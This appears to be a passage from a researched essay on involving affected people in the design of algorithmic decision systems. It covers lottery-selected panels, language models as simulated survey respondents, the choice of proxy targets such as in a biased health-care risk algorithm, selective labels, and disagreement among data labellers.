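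Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes training affected people to take part in technical discussions. Its model is the US Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as the design of drug trials and which outcomes to measure. Officials came to value patients' knowledge during the AIDS epidemic, when patients demanded to be heard. Lenhart wants the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to pilot the use of similar representatives in purchasing systems that decide about housing, jobs or bail. The standards agency NIST would try them in standard-setting, and Congress could write the programme into new laws. She warns that it could turn into "participation washing", in which people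 attend for show and have no influence. She doesn't discuss the risk that a representative who has spent three years among procurement officers may represent applicants more skilfully but have less in common with them.

### Small groups and lotteries

Suppose 3 per cent of the households on the list, or 120, include a wheelchair user, and the city draws 30 households at random for a panel. Each draw has a 97 per cent chance of missing this group, so the chance that the panel includes none of them is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. The chance that exactly one such household is selected, and has to speak for the other 119, is about 37 per cent. With a panel of 100, the chance of having none falls to 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

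A quota can guarantee seats for a small group, but reserving two seats for each of fifteen such groups would fill a panel of 30 unless some members belonged to several groups. It is often cheaper to hold a separate session with, for example, ten wheelchair users and have the panel hear from them.

Organisers can't draw a panel straight from the population, because most people decline to take part. They invite thousands at random, and those who accept form a pool, which usually contains too many graduates. A program then selects a panel from the pool that meets quotas for sex, age, education and so on. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, point out that meeting these quotas conflicts with another aim of lotteries, giving everyone an equal chance.

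Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats. Eighty are graduates, though only half the city's adults are, and the quota is 8 to 12 graduates. Giving every volunteer an equal 20 per cent chance would select 16 graduates on average, which is above the quota. If the program always picks 8 graduates, a graduate's chance is 8/80, or 10 per cent, and a non-graduate's is 12/20, or 60 per cent. If it always picks 12, the chances are 15 and 40 per cent, which is as close to equal as the quota allows.

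With six or seven overlapping quotas, nobody can work this out by hand. Older programs such as LEGACY, which the British Sortition Foundation used, chose people one at a time and tried to avoid anyone who might make a quota impossible to meet later. This produced valid panels but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' program, LEXIMIN, builds a collection of valid panels and assigns them probabilities that make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance, and so on, and draws one panel using the final probabilities. In the largest of their ten real cases, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so equal chances would have been 6.4 per cent. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent.

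The program equalises chances only among volunteers, so somebody who throws the invitation away still has no chance of being selected. It also gives volunteers an incentive to lie, because LEXIMIN raises low probabilities without limiting how high the others become. In the example, a graduate who hides her degree raises her chance from 15 to about 38 per cent, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) notes that under LEXIMIN a volunteer can sometimes guarantee herself a seat by lying.

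de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, add that LEXIMIN spreads its probability over only a few panels, which can tie some volunteers' chances closely together. Their alternative makes every valid panel equally likely, as if the organisers drew names from a hat, checked the quotas and started again until a draw passed. It handled 78 of 86 real lotteries. When they left out one category of quota, such as age, its panels were more likely than LEXIMIN-style ones to meet that quota by luck. This is useful to groups that nobody thought to protect. Individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, though a second version of the method lets organisers fix those chances first and randomises everything else.

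### People who cannot attend

Pay, childcare, interpreters and evening sessions will bring in many people who would otherwise stay away. Children need a different arrangement. Parents usually speak for them, and usually should, but a father may want the flat near his work while his daughter wants the one near her school. The city can ask older children directly. For younger ones, it can appoint someone, perhaps a school social worker, whose only task is to report how each option would affect children and what evidence supports that assessment. If the representative's reports always match what the housing department already wanted, the arrangement has probably failed.

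Philosophers disagree about whether distant future people have a claim to be included. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. A familiar argument for such a view is that a large policy change also changes who meets and has children. The people who later live under the policy would not otherwise have existed, so it hasn't made them worse off. Many people find this hard to accept, since a policy that leaves a ruined city seems to wrong whoever lives there.

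This problem mostly doesn't arise for the housing list. Nearly everyone who will apply in five years is alive now but doesn't yet know they will need a flat. The city can use households that applied last year, or tenants who are behind on their rent, as stand-ins for them.

### Language models as simulated participants

Designers have long been tempted to guess what absent people would say, so Ajmani and colleagues rule out replacing interviews with a thought experiment. Researchers can make a more elaborate guess by describing a person or group, such as a blind 40-year-old woman living in America, to a language model and asking it to answer as that person or group would. Companies sell this as a quick substitute for surveys and user tests.

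Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They asked people to speak for their own group and asked outsiders to imitate it. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the imitations. When prompted to give a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, for instance, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers suggest this happens because online text rarely records who wrote it, so the words "blind person" appear mainly where somebody is talking about blind people. The models also gave less varied answers for each group than people did, which the researchers suggest is because training rewards the most likely wording. Answers from GPT-4 and its predecessor varied especially little, tending to cover only three of five possible positions in 100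 answers. The researchers attribute this to how GPT models are aligned, or trained to behave acceptably. The misportrayal didn't appear when the task was to label a message as offensive or not.

These models date from 2023, and defenders think engineers can fix such faults. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects across 70 survey experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers gave a model long interviews with 1,052 people. Its predictions of their survey answers were 85 per cent as accurate as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier, with smaller gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for now only for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little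 harm.

False positives are common, however. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

More personal data has helped less than the interview study suggested. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the two on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation between participants' and twins' answers was about 0.20. Average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.746 for twins built only from demographic facts. Twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated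 people, who are the people on most housing lists. Their answers were also more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the participants' own. An agency that tested a decision system on simulated applicants could therefore overestimate how readily real applicants would accept it.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent measurement of how well models simulate survey respondents. It counts a model as worth *r* respondents if the model's average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were each worth between 6 and 23 respondents. For a question on which the public splits 60 to 40, a sample of 23 is typically off by about ten percentage points. All sixteen models combined were worth only 25 respondents, because they make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong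 by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

Their results for subgroups favour simulation more. On recent American polls, the strongest model alone estimated a subgroup's answers as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members, or 163 when it was given the real result for the whole population. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people would include about 30 members of a 3 per cent group, so a model given the population result could be more accurate. But this requires a real survey to supply that result, and the subgroups were ones that American pollsters report every week, such as age groups and party supporters. In surveys from Africa and Latin America, where fewer people leave traces online, even the best model was only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 people. Models have probably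 learned even less about wheelchair users on one city's housing list.

Other work from late 2026 points to two remaining weaknesses: simulated answers show too much knowledge and too little uncertainty. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the model predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about one of the topics, when the true figure was 56 per cent. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites a comparison in which people chose "not sure" four times as often as simulated respondents. Both faults matter in design work because designers need to hear from applicants who don't understand the form. Models are better at predicting which way a group differs from the average. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, reports that his own model got the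 direction right 84 per cent of the time on European opinion surveys, with two Claude models close behind. He founded the company that sells the model, and he has not released it or its training data.

Better models may reduce all these errors, but even a perfect forecast of what applicants would say wouldn't let them bargain, change their minds after hearing an argument, or refuse. In Pitkin's terms, the forecast would resemble them without acting for them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) recounts the worry that simulated research creates an illusion of involvement while silencing real stakeholders, and suggests that even people who help design a simulation of themselves may come to trust it too much.

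An accurate simulation can still endanger the people it represents. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) observes that a good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government plan services for them or plan their deportation. The paper argues that governments should not be allowed to simulate a population without its participation. Under its proposal, members of that population would help choose the scenarios and outcomes beforehand, check the results against their own experience, and have a formal way to contest them. The paper treats disagreement between the model and the community as a failure of the model.

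Simulation can still help prepare for consultation. The city could test a draft questionnaire on a model to look for objections that its staff had missed. It should then send the questionnaire to the wheelchair users themselves. There are only 120 such households, so the city can write to all of them.

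## Choosing what the system predicts

In the invented city, advocates objected that women staying with relatives would score low. They were disputing the choice of target variable, so a model that predicted it more accurately would not have satisfied them.

Designers usually predict a proxy because organisations keep records for their own purposes. Hospitals record what they bill, police record arrests, and schools record test scores. They don't record how ill, how dangerous or how well taught a person is, because no instrument measures those things. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the social science term "construct" for such a quantity, which people can only infer from what they can observe.

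Even income can be measured wrongly in this way. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages she received in a one-month period, with the start date set by when she applied. If her employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period, and the system would record her monthly income as £2,000 and cut her benefit.

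### Checking a proxy

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture and is useful for the purpose at hand. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven checks, drawn from political science, education and psychology. They add a test of reliability, which asks whether repeated measurements agree when nothing has changed. The city could have run all eight on shelter entry as a proxy for housing need:

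| Check | What it asks | A test the city could run |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the household's situation does? | Score the same households a month apart |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Show caseworkers the twenty highest and twenty lowest scores |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | List what "need" includes, such as violence or overcrowding, and mark what shelter records miss |
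| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures people already have good reason to trust? | Compare scores with assessments from home visits |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something else instead? | See whether scores depend on sex or on distance to the nearest shelter |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the designers did not use? | Check later hospital visits and missed school |
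| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about the construct? | See whether scores rise after an eviction |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Ask whether families would enter a shelter in order to qualify |

The table omits the usual test of a model, which compares its predictions with records held back from training. That test measures how well the model predicts the proxy, but not whether the proxy is a good one.

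Some failures are easy to spot, such as when a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Convergent validity, the agreement between measures of the same thing, is easier to get wrong because two measures can agree by sharing a flaw. Scores that predict reoffending from arrest records will tend to agree with one another because those records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues call this kind of problem target misalignment.

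### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-documented case of a misleading target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care management programme, which provides extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

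The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

Cost was a reasonable target because sicker people generally cost more and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The software also predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness in the Black patients.

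A score is calibrated for an outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever group they belong to. This one was roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness. Suppose two patients will each cost $12,000 next year. One sees specialists readily and has four conditions that cost $3,000 each. The other struggles to get time off work and has five conditions that cost $2,400 each. A perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score. In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, even though everyone had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

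They then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target. For each model they looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black share of those patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
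| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the models' performance changed much less. The study also reports a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, in the Black share of patients above the original cut-off. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. Because it measures the size of the original disparity, a designer who changes a target should expect a change closer to the figures in the table.

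Doctors' discretion did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had drawn names at random within each score level. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this change only on records and hoped to build it into a later version. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the top health insurers, two major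 hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now has reviewers ask, at the design stage, whether the target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets using data from only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

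*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the same programme to determine which inputs a model should use when its target is a proxy. More inputs are not always better. For instance, the number of past specialist visits may improve a forecast of cost mainly because it shows who has easy access to specialists, which is what made cost misleading.

The better targets also have faults. A count of chronic conditions gives the same weight to mild asthma and heart failure, and it misses any illness that no doctor has diagnosed. All three targets also rest on the hospital's assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme. The study did not test that assumption.

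### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies face the same problem with a different construct. They want to show people posts that are worth their time, but they can directly record only behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering on it for at least two minutes. This kind of ranking treats engagement as a revealed preference, which means assuming that people want the posts they engage with. The alternative is to predict stated preferences, or what people say they want when asked.

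*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what the engagement algorithm on Twitter, now X, selected for users with what they said they wanted to see. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar ones.

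The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. Compared with the chronological tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Readers liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a poor guide to what readers said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

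Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each reader from the ten tweets she had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards her opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this one-sidedness. The researchers caution that half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so readers may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose.

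Another weakness of stated preferences is that they depend on who answers. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 per cent, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38. People may also like the idea of a feed more than they like using it. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says satisfaction drops sharply on a chronological feed and engagement can fall by half. Mosseri has a commercial interest in saying so, since Australia was consulting on whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed, but his claim is consistent with the slight overall preference for the algorithm in the Twitter audit.

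People also cannot rate every post, and they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid such answers by asking 20 young adults to design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants had said they wanted good news sources but had engaged with poor ones. They chose better sources for the imaginary person. However, the researchers had excluded the four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common the gap is.

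How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed built from an interview with them over the baseline by 48 to 29 per cent. When they instead set up a feed through a structured manual process, the split was 33 to 28 per cent, too close to show a real preference.

Newer field experiments have tried targets other than clicks or what users say they want. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people. Showing them fewer posts hostile to the opposing party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Stanford University (2025) equates this with three years of change in national attitudes. Reposts and favourites did not change significantly.

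*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Over six months, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. Choosing a target may therefore involve deciding whether a small benefit to society justifies a slightly worse experience for users.

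In several of these alternatives, a language model judged which posts qualified, so its judgment was also a proxy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. Designers can also ask users to do a version of the face validity check. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side and picked which one had more content reflecting a value they held.

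All these experiments probably miss part of a target's effect, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads, and gradually change what they write. If a whole platform changed its target, the people who post on it would adapt too.

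### Questions for the people affected

Suppose a care programme has two places left and four candidates. The hospital has two models, and for the sake of argument both are perfectly accurate:

| Patient | Emergency and hospital costs next year | Rank by cost | Chronic conditions that will flare up | Rank by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | $22,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
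| Carla | $8,000 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | $12,000 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ben gets one of the two places under either target. The other goes to Ana under the first target and to Carla under the second. Ana has severe heart failure, and a nurse who kept her out of hospital could spare her weeks on a ward. Carla has the most illness to manage but costs little because she rarely sees a doctor. Better data wouldn't settle which of them should get the place, since both forecasts are correct. If the two targets were combined in one index, people would still disagree about how much weight to give each.

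Analysts can tell the hospital what each target predicts and whom it favours. For other questions they need the patients:

- **What would count as help?** Ana may care less about avoiding hospital than about being able to climb her own stairs, which neither model predicts.
- **Why is something missing from your record?** In the claims data, Carla's missed check-ups look like good health. She can explain that the clinic closes before her shift ends.
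- **Did you want what you chose?** A log of emergency visits can't show whether Dev prefers the emergency room or couldn't get an appointment anywhere else, just as a click can't show whether a reader was interested or appalled.
- **What would you do if you knew the target?** Patients who learn that emergency visits raise their score might go more often, and they can tell the hospital so before it starts.

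The answers may be wrong or unusual, but analysts can test them. If Carla is right about the clinic, other people who work late shifts should also have fewer visits than expected from their blood tests.

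## Choosing and labelling the data

A model learns only from what somebody recorded, so a better target would not have filled the gap in Carla's records. After choosing the target, designers must also decide whose records to include, which features (facts about each person) the model may use, which past decisions to treat as correct, and who will label the unlabelled examples.

### Records and features

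Suppose the invented city had gone ahead with its housing score. Its shelter records contain few women, so the designers might have added records from women's refuges, schools and hospitals. But a mother who told a school nurse that her children were sleeping on a sofa wasn't trying to help the city rank households. She might welcome this use if it got her a flat, or fear that child protection workers would see the record. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the people affected should decide together which kinds of data a system may use. Asking each person separately for consent doesn't let them weigh a shared benefit against a shared loss of privacy. Few people have views about single records, so the paper suggests asking what mix they want, such as half shelter records, half refuge records and nothing from the police.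 The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on real people.

Some features are better left out. A person's address, for instance, can distort a model's predictions, much as the number of specialist visits could in the care programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* considers two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives where police patrol heavily. He has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, he is also less likely to offend again. But police are more likely to arrest him again, so a model trained on arrests will use his address to give him the higher risk score.

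The paper's rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying the rule requires an assumption about unrecorded crimes. The paper used 25,918 real felony cases but had to simulate who reoffended.

### Deleting a sensitive feature

The city might try to protect women by deleting sex from its records. Suppose the records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that 10 per cent of the men entered a shelter but only 2 per cent of the women did, because so many shelters admit only men. Suppose also that 800 of the women and 100 of the men receive child benefit, and that recipients and non-recipients of the same sex enter shelters at the same rate. A model that sees only child benefit will give recipients a risk of 2.9 per cent (26 entries among 900 people) and everyone else a risk of 8.5 per cent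 (94 among 1,100). Women will still score lower on average, at 4 per cent compared with 8 per cent for men.

Deleting sex from the data has cut the gap from 8 points to 4, but receipt of child benefit keeps the rest in place. Other features, such as part-time work, could widen it again. The model also now underrates fathers who receive child benefit.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measured this kind of effect in Adult, a standard dataset of American census records. Features that served as proxies for sex raised men's scores by 7.49 points on average and lowered women's by 7.95.

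The city needs to know applicants' sex to discover any of this. A common audit measure, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that the system flags, and nobody can calculate it without knowing who belongs to which group. Researchers could show the care programme's bias against Black patients only because the hospital's data included race. Some corrections also need group labels. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), one method that used labels to train a fairer model became ordinary training without them.

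The city could keep data on sex in a separate file, open to testers but not to the model or to housing officers. A separate file is less reassuring for facts that are dangerous to hold, such as a refugee's religion. The groups concerned should therefore help decide which facts the city keeps and when it deletes them.

### Outcomes that only some people have

A welfare office can't learn that a claim was wrong unless someone investigates it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing, credit and financial auditing. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

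Suppose two groups of claimants make mistakes equally often, but the office has investigated group A four times as often as group B, choosing people at random within each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims that are really wrong | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Claimants investigated | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims found | 100 | 25 |
| Error rate if all other claims count as correct | 1% | 0.25% |
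| Error rate among investigated claims only | 5% | 5% |

If the designers label every uninvestigated claim "correct", the model will rate group A as four times as risky as group B. If the office then divides next year's 2,500 investigations in proportion to apparent risk, it will again assign 2,000 to group A and 500 to group B, find about 100 and 25 wrong claims, and take this as confirmation.

Leaving out the uninvestigated claims gives the right answer here only because the office chose at random which claims to investigate. If officials had investigated people in group B only on strong suspicion, they might have found 100 wrong claims among the 500. Group B would then appear to have an error rate of 20 per cent and look four times as risky as group A.

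*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) found that, other things being equal, police were more likely to search Black people than white people after a stop, but were about as likely to find contraband when they searched. A model that labelled everyone who was not searched as carrying nothing would wrongly predict that Black people were more likely to carry contraband.

Testing the model on old records will not reveal the mistake. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve. Fairness tests have this weakness too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a lender can accept similarly qualified people from two groups without treating the groups fairly as a whole, since its records contain no repayment data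 for the people it rejected.

A common correction is reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others, as Amsterdam did for its welfare check. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the officials saw. Reweighting cannot help if officials never investigated a certain kind of case. The paper proposes using the experts' own decision as the label where experts consistently agree. In simulations of a child abuse hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that this kind of approach did best except in one set of conditions where it was known to fail. But experts may agree because they share a prejudice, which the model would then learn as fact.

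The problem is worse if officials acted on something they didn't record, such as a claimant's manner on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data then give only a range of possible answers. If the office assumes nothing about the 9,500 uninvestigated people in group B, the number of wrong claims could be from 25 to 9,525. To estimate the number precisely, the office has to assume that officials chose whom to investigate as if at random among people with similar records, and that everyone had some chance of being investigated.

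The most reliable remedy is to choose some claims for investigation at random. By checking 400 randomly chosen people in each group, the office would find about 20 wrong claims in each and could estimate both error rates to within about two percentage points. It would also investigate about 760 people whose claims were correct. Claimants should have a say in whether the estimates are worth that intrusion.

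### When labellers disagree

To find women who are staying with relatives, the city might pay people to read applicants' letters and mark whether each household is in danger. Suppose one in five of the available readers has been homeless with children and always marks a family sleeping on a relative's sofa as in danger, while the rest never do. The city draws five readers at random for each letter and keeps the majority's answer.

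Such a family gets the label "in danger" only if at least three of the five readers of its letter come from the minority. The chance of that is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 5.8 per cent. The model will therefore learn from about 94 of every 100 such letters that these families are safe. With 25 readers per letter, the chance falls to about 0.04 per cent. Adding readers helps correct careless mistakes, which fall on different letters each time, but here it removes a view that the same people consistently hold about the same kind of letter. The model would then score as nearly perfect when tested against the majority labels.

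Bachmann and colleagues contrast the usual "hard" label with a "soft" label, which keeps the minority view in the data by recording how the readers split, here 20 per cent for danger. But if the city acts only above 50 per cent, the family still gets no help, and the figure doesn't show that the dissenters are the readers who have lived this way. Changing the voting rule won't settle whether their experience should give them more weight.

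Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that makes designers answer this question openly. They tried it on toxic, or abusive, online comments:

1. They took 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The raters had stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics.
2. They trained a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will like. It used the comment's text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past ratings.
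3. A designer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics. Six seats might go to women and four to Black raters, for example.
4. For each new comment, the system draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the result of the median jury.
5. The designer can see how the juries split and what smallest change in the seats would reverse the decision.

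On average, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier that makes the same prediction for every rater. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The researchers then asked online moderators to compose juries. The original raters were 74 per cent white, and the share of non-white members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as large. Across the 16 juries analysed, an average of 13.6 per cent of decisions switched between toxic and non-toxic, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The changes were mostly on divisive comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time when the decision had changed, compared with 37.2 per cent when it had not.

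The study compared the system with a conventional classifier, so some of these changes may have come from the more accurate model rather than the new juries. The study also did not measure whether the targets of abusive comments preferred the new decisions. Moderators chose the makeup of the juries, and the system voted on the raters' behalf without involving them.

### How much a labeller's identity predicts

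The moderators filled seats by race, gender and politics, which helps only if those characteristics predict how people will judge. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks, including rating offensiveness and politeness. Giving a language model a labeller's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions almost not at all when it had never seen that person's labels. When it had, the information helped somewhat, but mainly for people whose combination of characteristics was unique and so identified them. Giving the model an actual identifier for each labeller helped far more. Similarly, jury learning's average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81 without individual identities.

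In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful or offensive language. In two of them, no characteristic of the labellers had a clear effect by itself. Combinations of labeller and text characteristics mattered more. In one dataset, for instance, hateful words affected older labellers' ratings more than younger labellers'. In another, labellers' views on whether a particular comment should be removed were among the few consistent predictors of how toxic they rated it.

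Labellers' demographics can have a small effect on labels overall but a large one for some groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in labels of sexism, and men and women judged much alike, but the odds that a Black labeller would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white labeller. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found detectable but generally small demographic differences in labels of election posts. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a weak demographic signal in ratings of harmful conversations but a strong one, especially for age, in ratings of how doctors talk to patients.

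Identity seems to matter most when the text is about the labeller's own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm in posts about women or LGBTQ+ people that members considered harmless, but tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people. The 27.5 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of membership, because any two sets of three raters will disagree on some posts, and agreement in this study was only moderate. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, concludes that comparing members with outsiders misses the range of views among members.

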